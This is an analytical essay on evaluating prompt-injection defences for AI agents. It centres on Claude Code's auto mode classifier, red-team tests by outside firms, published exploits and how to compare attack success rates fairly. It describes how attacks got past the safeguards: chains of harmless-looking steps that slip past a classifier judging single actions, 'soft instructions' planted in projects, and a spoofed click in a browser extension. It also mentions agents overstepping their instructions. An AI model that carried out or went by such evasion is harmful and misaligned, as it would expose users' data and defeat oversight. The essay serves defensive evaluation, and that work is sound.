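Claude Code, a coding agent, runs commands on its user's computer and used to ask for approval before most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people stop paying close attention when they see so many. Some users turned the requests off. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an alternative in which software decides what the agent may do. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

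Auto mode has two safeguards. A probe scans what the agent's tools return, such as a web page or a file. If the content looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but still passes the content to the model. A classifier, which is also a Claude model, then checks the agent's actions before they run. It makes a quick first decision that errs towards blocking, then uses step-by-step reasoning to check again anything it flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, skip the classifier.

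The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the model's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't. It also removes the tool results, because injections arrive in them. Suppose an injection on a web page causes the agent to try to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The classifier never receives the page, but it does receive the attempt to send passwords, which the user didn't request. However, the classifier can't check what a downloaded file contains or what led the agent to take an action.

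In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The second figure is imprecise, since nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic had tuned it mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, but it can also block actions that have other causes.

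The main argument for auto mode is that people are worse at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who were asked, partway through a coding session, to approve a clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

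### The 720 failed attacks

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, in which a successful attack would cause irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. It optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried each scenario 10 times on newer models. For comparison, it also tested OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar mode called Auto-review.

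| Model and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% each (0 of 720) |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, no permission checks | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

By the rule of three, no successes in 720 attempts gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the attack success rate if the attempts were independent. If we count the 72 scenarios as the trials instead, the limit is about 4%. The second figure is safer because successful attacks tend to cluster in a few scenarios.

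The test provides little evidence about auto mode because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode about two attacks to stop. Codex's reviewer had far more attacks to stop, and it cut the number of successes by about 70%. Anthropic's browser test is better evidence for auto mode, because Opus 4.8 failed often there without auto mode and almost never with it.

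Anthropic notes that Trajectory Labs gave both agents its own browser tools, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of everything that might protect a user. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published, which could change the 5.83% figure.

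The comparison with Codex otherwise looks reasonable. Attacks developed on a Claude model should, if anything, work better on other Claude models, and Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting while the Claude models ran at least one step below their highest. Anthropic paid for the test but didn't have the scenarios, so it would have been hard for Anthropic to tune a model to them.

### Apollo's test of the classifier

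Another outside test, by the AI safety company Apollo Research, examined whether the classifier, without the model, would stop a harmful action. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

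Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is probably slightly too low as an estimate for new attacks, because Anthropic had worked from some of the attacks in those sets. On the unseen attacks, which nobody could have patched individually, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new one would be 6% plus about 1.8%, or nearly 8%, which would still be a real improvement.

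Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing a method and reports no rates, so the figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

Multiplying the two tests' failure rates assumes that attacks which fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the classifier. On that assumption, if an injection gets past the model 0.09% of the time and the classifier then misses 7% of the resulting actions, about one attempt in 16,000 would succeed.

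### What outside researchers found

On 12 August, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet reported in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* that Opus 5 ran untrusted code in 6 of 10 trials with auto mode at its default settings. Two weeks later, Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported success rates of 60–80% in small samples for an attack that began when a user asked for a summary of a website (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, those percentages come from three sets of five runs, with three, three and four successes.

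The AI Now Institute had already published Friendly Fire, its attack on agents that review other people's code, in July. The institute tested Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. It didn't test Opus 5 or Fable 5, so its results don't contradict the zero for Opus 5. It reports repeating the attack successfully numerous times but gives no success rate. Sonnet 5 was also in the Trajectory Labs test, and auto mode was on in both. It resisted all 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs test but ran the attacker's code in Friendly Fire.

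Claude Code is still not an easy target. Auto mode blocked four of veganmosfet's 10 trials. Veganmosfet had a working exploit and reason to make the product look weak, but calls the combination of Opus 5 and auto mode "the hardest prompt injection challenge I have seen up to now".

### Why the results differ

Small samples don't explain the gap. The weakest of these results, three successes in five trials, still makes a true success rate below about 15% unlikely. That 15% is well above 4%, the more cautious upper limit from the 720 failed attempts.

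Selection explains more of the difference. Each exploit's success rate describes an attack that a researcher kept because it worked, while the Trajectory Labs figure is an average over 72 scenarios, so the figures are consistent. Selection does not explain what the successful attacks had that the 72 scenarios lacked.

An outdated version of Claude Code doesn't explain the different results, at least for Opus 5. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205, and veganmosfet broke a later one, 2.1.228, the first release in which auto mode could be the default on a Mac. An update between the two might have introduced a weakness. Versions could matter more for Friendly Fire, because the newest version that the AI Now Institute attacked was 2.1.199. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists new kinds of action that auto mode began blocking in versions 2.1.200, 2.1.203 and 2.1.205.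 None of these changes seems aimed at an attack like Friendly Fire, so 2.1.205 may well have been vulnerable too.

The two kinds of test also tested different parts of the product. In the Trajectory Labs test, the model stopped almost every attack before the classifier was needed, so the 720 attempts hardly tested the classifier. In the exploits, the model did what the attacker wanted, and the classifier was the last barrier. The classifier sometimes made things worse. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, highlights a few of Rehberger's runs in which Claude detected that it had started malicious software and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

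Tuning an attack to its target probably matters a great deal. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks on an older model and transferred them, while veganmosfet and Rehberger worked on Opus 5 with auto mode on. Google's experiment with Gemini 2.5 showed that newly developed attacks can be much stronger than transferred ones. Anthropic presumably knew about this limitation of transferred attacks, since Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, contributed to its announcement.

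Friendly Fire, however, is evidence against relying on tuning alone. The AI Now Institute wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and it worked unchanged on two newer Claude models and on a competitor's agent. Evidently, an attack can transfer well if it exploits a weakness that all these products share.

That weakness seems to be in how they handle harmless-looking material, so the type of attack is the best-supported explanation. According to Crosley, every step of Rehberger's attack was reasonable in isolation and the harm came from the combination, whereas the classifier judges one action at a time. This slightly understates what the classifier receives, which includes the agent's earlier actions but not the content those actions brought in. Anthropic's list of things to block includes running downloaded code, so the company had foreseen the danger, but the classifier didn't always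 detect it.

An attack of this kind can get past both safeguards by looking harmless. If nothing in the content looks like an injection, the probe has nothing to flag, and if the resulting action looks like ordinary work, the classifier is unlikely to block it. The one-in-16,000 estimate is therefore far too low for such attacks. Nassi's dormant instructions also avoided looking like plain commands and showed a similar pattern.

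The type of attack is hard to separate from its tuning in these cases, because a researcher who spends weeks on one product tends both to find an unusual approach and to fit it closely to that product.

### Whether it was prompt injection

Rehberger presented his finding as indirect prompt injection, but a reader of the programming forum Lobste.rs objected that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed with the reader on 30 August and called it a "confused environment attack", meaning that the attacker sets up the agent's environment so that an action the agent chooses on its own causes harm.

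If prompt injection requires the model to follow an instruction that its user or developer didn't intend, the objection seems correct. It also gives Anthropic a fair defence, because Trajectory Labs measured resistance to prompt injection, and an attack that isn't prompt injection can't show that the measurement was wrong.

The defence applies less well to the other exploits. The AI Now Institute put text into the project to steer the agent, and veganmosfet describes using "soft instructions" that guide the model from one step to the next. Neither gives an obvious order, but in both cases the agent does what the attacker's text suggests, which fits the usual definition of prompt injection. Excluding Rehberger's attack would therefore still leave at least two exploits that the 720 attempts didn't predict.

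The distinction matters less to users, because someone who asks for a summary of a website and gets malicious software has the same problem whatever the attack is called. It matters more to people who design safeguards, because a probe that looks for hidden instructions can't find an attack that contains none. It also matters to anyone reading the test result, since a product could have a true prompt injection rate of zero and still be easy to attack through its surroundings.

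### What Anthropic says auto mode is for

Anthropic didn't treat the behaviour Rehberger reported as a vulnerability. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's position that the behaviour is working as designed. By Crosley's account, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. It doesn't expect the classifier to catch determined attacks made of harmless-looking steps. On this view, the real boundary is isolation, which means running the agent in a container or virtual machine, where it can't reach the rest of the computer, and restricting its network access.

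This is sound engineering advice. A container limits the damage from an attack whether or not anyone recognises it, and Rehberger recommends much the same precautions. However, Anthropic says that isolation, though safe, is laborious because each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access weakens it. The AI Now Institute also cites two recent vulnerabilities in Claude Code's own sandbox.

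Anthropic hasn't said this consistently. When it launched auto mode in March, it still recommended isolated environments. By September, a page in its documentation warned that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" but listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in that mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence.

Some Anthropic staff made stronger claims in public. Willison quotes Cat Wu as saying, shortly before the August results, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Another employee, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison asked for more independent confirmation, and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running a malicious package that a project's instructions presented as a normal part of its tests. The exploits of the following weeks suggest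 he was right to be cautious.

Crosley considers Anthropic's reply to Rehberger the honest statement and thinks the company should never have marketed 0.00% as a property of the product. That criticism seems fair. The announcement did say that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. But summarising a website isn't a high-stakes change, so someone who read that advice would have had no reason to take precautions before doing it.

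Anthropic tightened auto mode further in version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, which no longer automatically approves several ways to bypass network limits or obtain cloud credentials. Crosley points out that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that this would have stopped Rehberger's attack. Developers who read untrusted content in auto mode still need isolation, regardless of what the documentation lists as necessary.

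### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's browser test looks like another case in which a perfect score coincided with a working attack. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder described as near immunity in Anthropic's own software. In the same month, The Hacker News (2026) reported an unpatched flaw in Claude in Chrome, the browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is logged in.

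The company Manifold Security had found that another extension could imitate a user's click to start one of nine tasks built into Claude's extension. Three of these tasks read the user's email, latest document or calendar. The attacker needs a malicious extension that is already in the victim's browser and can run code on Anthropic's website, which is much harder to arrange than a poisoned web page. The attacker also can't write new instructions, only choose among the nine tasks.

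By default, the user still has to approve the task, and Manifold rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs without approval, and the rating rises to 9.6. The approval step may protect users less than the lower rating implies. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and people may approve a request to read their own email just as readily.

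Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem from an earlier report of a flaw called ClaudeBleed. ClaudeBleed had let other extensions give Claude any instruction, and the limit of nine tasks was part of Anthropic's response. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension, eight releases after the one Manifold had first examined, and found the same code. Anthropic had not released a patch as of 14 July, and The Hacker News found no advisory or CVE number.

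The perfect score and the flaw concern different components. Anthropic developed the browser test for both Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork but ran the 129 scenarios through Cowork. The attacks were in web pages that the model read. The flaw Manifold reported is in the extension's code that decides whether a click came from the user, and the attack works whether the extension uses Opus, Sonnet or Fable.

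Better resistance to injection wouldn't help here, because Anthropic wrote the task and the model has every reason to think the user chose it. Auto mode's classifier would probably approve the task too, since it compares the agent's actions with what the user seems to have requested. Trajectory Labs also replaced the companies' extensions with its own browser tools, so neither of Anthropic's perfect scores applies to the extension that people install.

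Manifold classifies its attack as indirect prompt injection because it triggers one of the extension's prompts. That is a loose use of the term, since the attacker supplies no text. The flaw is channel-level, and the 129 scenarios could not have shown whether it existed. Another flaw in the extension, which Anthropic patched earlier in 2026, is closer to what the browser test measures because it let any website insert prompts without the user noticing. But those prompts apparently entered through the extension itself rather than through a page Claude was reading, so a test in Cowork would probably have missed them too.

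## What a fair comparison needs

One response to conflicting results like these is that success rates and exploits should not be compared, because a rate measures how often attacks succeed, while an exploit shows that an attack can succeed. On this view, the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code are compatible with the later exploits, just as an airline's low accident rate is compatible with news of a crash.

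A low reported attack success rate doesn't disprove a working exploit, or the reverse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They criticise many comparisons of attack success rates, but not attacks used only as an "existence proof", where testers look for examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is.

The response fails when a company has to decide whether a product, such as an email assistant, is safe enough to deploy, because both kinds of evidence bear on that decision. People already use them this way. Anthropic published its 0% attack success rate a week before it made auto mode the default, and Crosley cited an exploit in arguing that auto mode isn't a security boundary. A company choosing a product needs to estimate how likely an attacker with a given goal, skill and budget is to succeed against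 the version the company will run. A rate and an exploit can both inform that estimate if each comes with enough detail about the attacker and the product.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft study jailbreaks, but their reasoning also applies to prompt injection. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates future patients' chance of survival. To specify that probability, a tester has to define what counts as success and what goals, resources and information the attackers have.

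Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its probability accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients took part.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unfair comparison in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and counted the most promising, but collected a single response with the established one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries could explain much of the gap.

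Repetition alone can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues earlier reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the jailbreak method may have added very little beyond repetition.

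Scoring errors can also distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge (a person or a program) reports will on average be

measured rate = h × α + f × (1 − α)

where h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems.

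A judge's false alarms matter most when the true rate is low, as many vendors' rates are. Suppose attacks on two assistants both succeed 0.1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes on one assistant and 0.2% on the other, the measured rates will be about 1.1% and 0.3%. One assistant will look almost four times as safe as the other, though they are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the judge's accuracy separately for each system. Prompt injection tests can often avoid the problem by using a program to check the outcome, for example whether an email went out.

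The list of attack goals can be wrong too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests that Chu and colleagues' study treated as harmful, and concluded that only one was clearly against OpenAI's policy to answer. A prompt injection test has the same weakness if some of the tasks it counts as malicious are harmless, like sending the innocuous email in CAISI's experiment.

### Matching the product and the attacker

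The same reasoning applies when somebody compares a rate with an exploit, but more details can differ.

Both tests have to use the same version and settings, or the effect of a patch or new feature may be mistaken for a difference between the attacks. A tester should record the model, the harness version, the permissions, the connected tools and the reasoning setting. Anyone can keep an old copy of software that runs on their own computer, but usually only the vendor can bring back an old version of a cloud service, so outsiders have to run both tests of a cloud service at about the same time.

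The tester also has to state whether the attacks faced the whole product or the model alone. Otherwise, readers may credit the model with stopping an attack that a filter caught, or blame it for a leak through a badly written allow-list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, divides the work between developers, who are responsible for the models, and deployers, who can add controls such as sandboxes. A developer therefore needs a figure for the model alone. An exploit has to get through every layer of a product, so the fair comparison is with the rate for the whole product.

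Attackers need the same goal, knowledge and budget for each product, or one product may look weak only because somebody tried harder to break it. The budget should include hours and money as well as attempts, since a person can spend a month preparing a single attempt.

A tester who wants to know how well products resist a capable attacker should use the same budget for each product but let the attacks differ, because an attack that suits one product may understate how vulnerable another is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice on capability tests that applies here by analogy. Evaluators should always score models' answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts when they want each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another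 can do.

The attacks should also be new to the vendor and tuned to the target. A vendor that has seen the attacks may have trained the model on them, which makes the measured success rate lower than it would be for new attacks. If the tester tuned the attacks to another model, the rate may be lower than attackers would achieve by practising on the real target. Vendors' tests often fail to meet one of these conditions, as the Trajectory Labs and GPT-Red tests did.

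Meeting both conditions is difficult because tuning an attack means sending it to the product, often on the vendor's own servers. The vendor could agree not to train on that traffic until the test is over. The tester can also develop attacks on some tasks and measure them on others, as CAISI did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a case study of how the choice of attacks can also undermine claims about the reliability of monitors, which watch AI systems for bad behaviour.

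The tester should publish both attempt-level and scenario-level rates, because readers can't calculate one from the other. Both rates need confidence intervals that allow for clustering, or readers may mistake chance variation for a difference between products. NIST has applied a suitable method, the generalised linear mixed model, to 22 language models on three ordinary benchmarks. In many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

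Success has to mean the same thing in the test and in the exploit report. If the test counts an attack as successful only when data reaches the attacker, but the report counts any forbidden command, the product will look less secure in the report because the definitions differ.

The tester should also measure how much ordinary work the product completes at the same settings. An assistant that refused to read any mail would have an attack success rate of 0% and would rank first if that were the only measure. Two of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested had this problem to a lesser degree.

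### What exploit reports should add

Researchers could make exploit reports, which usually leave out failed attempts, much easier to compare with test results by including:

- the product's version and settings, especially any that differ from the default
- the number of trials and successes with the final attack, counted after the researcher stopped changing it
- the approaches that failed, at least as a count and a short description
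- the hours and money spent, and any special access, such as the source code
- what the user had to do, from nothing at all to approving a request
- the severity, meaning what the attacker gained in the demonstration and could plausibly gain elsewhere
- the patch status, and whether the researcher attacked the patched version with the old attack or a new one.

The hours and failed approaches are the most useful additions, because readers can use them to estimate a success rate from exploits. Suppose a tester hires five researchers, gives each of them 40 hours with the same product, and records who finds a working attack. If two succeed, a similar researcher has an estimated 40% chance of breaking the product in a working week. This estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%, but neither an ordinary success rate nor an exploit report provides it.

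Researchers have reasons to leave these details out. A list of failed approaches can help competitors and criminals, and an attack that took three hours may seem less impressive than one that took three months. Time spent is also hard to compare between a beginner and an expert. Bounty programmes could require this information before paying and publish it without the attack itself. Even rough answers, such as "about a week", would be better than none.

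### One assistant with both records

Suppose a company is considering an email assistant called Courier, version 4.2. An outside team sets it up with a fictional company's mail. An attack succeeds if private data reaches an address that the team controls. The team spends 80 hours per setting developing the tuned attacks on practice scenarios. It then tries the attacks on 60 new scenarios, 20 times each, and has Courier do a set of ordinary tasks. When calculating confidence intervals, the team counts each scenario as one trial.

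| Courier's settings | Attacks | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | 95% interval for scenarios | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Public | 12 of 1,200 (1.0%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 2–16% | 92% |
| Safeguards off | Tuned | 96 of 1,200 (8.0%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 19–43% | 92% |
| Default safeguards | Tuned | 18 of 1,200 (1.5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4–21% | 89% |
| Default safeguards, mail to colleagues only | Tuned | 0 of 1,200 (0%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0–6% | 64% |

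Separately, researchers look for exploits without being limited to the 60 scenarios. They keep a log, run the final version of each attack 20 times, and try it again when version 4.3 comes out.

| Exploit | Settings and user's action | Successes in 4.2 | Effort | Severity | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email posing as an invoice query gets recent mail forwarded | Default; user asks for a summary | 14 of 20 | 35 hours, 22 failed approaches | High | 3 of 20 |
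| A calendar invitation carries private text to an outside guest | Mail to colleagues only; user asks for a meeting | 9 of 20 | 110 hours, 41 failed approaches | High | 0 of 20; outside guests blocked |
| An attachment changes its own summary | Any; user asks for a summary | 17 of 20 | 4 hours, 2 failed approaches | Low | Not patched |

The rate table helps the company choose its settings. The default safeguards cut the share of scenarios broken from 30% to 10% and lower the share of ordinary work completed by three percentage points, so the company should almost certainly keep them on. Restricting mail to colleagues lowers the share of work completed by another 25 points, which might be acceptable for a legal department but not for a sales team. The company could also use the table to compare Courier with a rival that went through the same test, or to check whether version 4.3 is worse than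 4.2.

The log shows that Courier could still send company data out in a calendar invitation under the strictest setting. The table's 0% doesn't reflect this because none of the 60 scenarios involved arranging a meeting. A company that wants the strictest setting should therefore wait for version 4.3 or switch off the calendar. The 0% is some evidence that the rule on outgoing mail works, but the tester would need to add calendar scenarios before using it to describe the whole product.

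The log also helps with decisions about patches. The invoice attack's successes fell from 14 in 20 trials to three, too large a drop to be luck. But the researchers reran the old email without rewriting it, so the result doesn't show how well version 4.3 would resist a new one. Before relying on the patch, the company could ask the researchers to spend another 35 hours attacking the new version.

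The company can use the effort figures to help judge which attackers to worry about. A criminal who plans to send the same email to thousands of companies can easily justify spending 35 hours on it. Spending 110 hours on the calendar attack makes sense only against valuable targets, but if somebody publishes the attack, copying it may take minutes. The altered summary takes very little work but does less damage, so the company might accept the risk and tell staff not to approve payments based on a summary.

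The log wouldn't show whether Courier is more secure than a rival with only one known exploit. Researchers spent 149 hours finding Courier's three, and the rival may have been tested for only ten. If the same researchers had spent 149 hours on each, the counts would be easier to compare, though the difference between three and one could still be due to chance.

Neither record gives the company a threshold for acceptable risk. A small shop whose mail contains few secrets might use Courier at its default settings. A law firm might decide that no available setting is both useful enough and safe enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that fits the law firm. The agency says a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions.

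### Who could run the tests

Vendors have the best access to their own systems. They can switch off individual safeguards, look at a classifier's scores, restore old versions and run every exploit that researchers send them. But they benefit from reporting a low attack success rate, and they choose which results to publish. Even an honest vendor may stop looking for attacks when a release date approaches.

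Paid evaluators are more independent, but how much more depends on the contract. For example, Trajectory Labs could keep its scenarios from Anthropic, but Anthropic itself published the miss rates from Apollo Research's test. An evaluator that depends on a vendor for future work also has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. This would be less of a problem if they agreed before the test that the evaluator may publish the results, whatever they are. The vendor could still ask for a delay while it patches a flaw.

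Government institutes don't sell agents or depend on vendors for income, but they generally need a vendor's cooperation to test anything the public can't buy. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI's findings aren't binding and that its methods aren't standardised. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected to the differences between AISI's approach and CAISI's. The objection is fair, because a company could get attack success rates from both governments and nobody could compare them.

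Open bounties bring in more attackers than any institute employs, and Gray Swan's bounty on finished products could show how well a complete agent resists attack. But sponsors often include the companies whose models are being attacked, and participants choose where to spend their time. Organisers also have to record failed attempts and hours spent, which participants have little reason to report accurately. Sharing the raw data with a public body makes the results easier to check. CAISI is to receive data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, including the strategies participants submitted, and plans to use it to improve its own measurements.

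A comparison would probably work best if several parties shared the work. A government institute or another independent body could write the scenarios and define success, the vendor could provide access to the product with and without safeguards, and paid experts and bounty hunters could supply the attacks. The independent body should publish the results, because it has the least to gain from a high or low attack success rate.

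### What official guidance covers

The most specific official advice is still CAISI's January 2025 post on agent hijacking, which recommends adaptive attacks, separate results for each malicious task and repeated attempts. More formal guidance mostly covers other kinds of test. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 covering only automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other evaluations later. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, Britain and the EU, built on that draft in July. The network's guidance leaves out red-teaming and tests of agents, and a prompt injection test combines both.

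In the US, CAISI asked for evidence on agent security in a Federal Register notice (2026) to inform its evaluation methods and guidelines. NIST plans separate sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. When it updated the page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, the page had a draft outline only for predictive AI, a different use. (An executive order in September had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for designing customised tests, including tests of agents. Such tests help an organisation assess its own product, but they don't make different vendors' rates comparable.

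NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, which would meet one of the conditions for a fair comparison. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that process images and text, not with attacks on agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers agents that exceed their instructions during training and evaluation. Its main definition, that of a control incident, excludes actions that an attacker directed, and so excludes successful prompt injections.

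The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software, but the code is voluntary. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes closer to a usable procedure. Developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then list the safeguards, gather evidence with outside help, plan regular reassessments, and explain why the evidence is sufficient. AISI designed these steps to address misuse by users, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim. The steps would still work if the developer also tested the harness and the routes by which data can leave the system.

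### The cost of testing and the risk of publishing

Adaptive testing is expensive mainly because it takes skilled people's time. The three tuned tests of Courier took 240 hours and the exploit log another 149. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $58,000. Preparing the scenarios also takes time. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and extending it before they could rely on it.

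A vendor that updates its product every few days can't repeat all this for each version. It could run a fixed set of attacks on every release and save adaptive tests for a new model, a new tool or a change in permissions. It should also run adaptive tests on a schedule, since attackers improve even when the product stays the same.

Testers can save money by stopping once a result is precise enough. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable. In a prompt injection test, it is usually better to spend the savings on new scenarios than on more attempts at the old ones, because successes cluster in particular scenarios. But stopping early is risky if the aim is to find rare successful attacks, because a run of failed attempts can look like a stable result even when a later one would work.

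Publishing attacks lets other researchers check the results, but it also gives criminals working attacks. With ordinary software, researchers commonly wait for a patch before publishing. That is harder with prompt injection, because a patch may block only one wording, and the same attack may work on other companies' products. The AI Now Institute's attack on Claude Code, for example, also worked on Codex. Researchers should tell every vendor whose product is likely to be vulnerable, not just the one they tested. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published work on how far the usual disclosure methods can be adapted to AI safeguards.

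Most readers don't need the full text of an attack. Researchers can help buyers by publishing the class of flaw, the conditions, the number of trials and the effort required, and share the text only with vendors and a trusted evaluator who can confirm that the attack works. Keeping attacks private also protects the test, because vendors may train on any attack that becomes public. After each round, a tester could publish a random half of the scenarios so that outsiders can judge their quality, and keep the other half to test the next version of the product.
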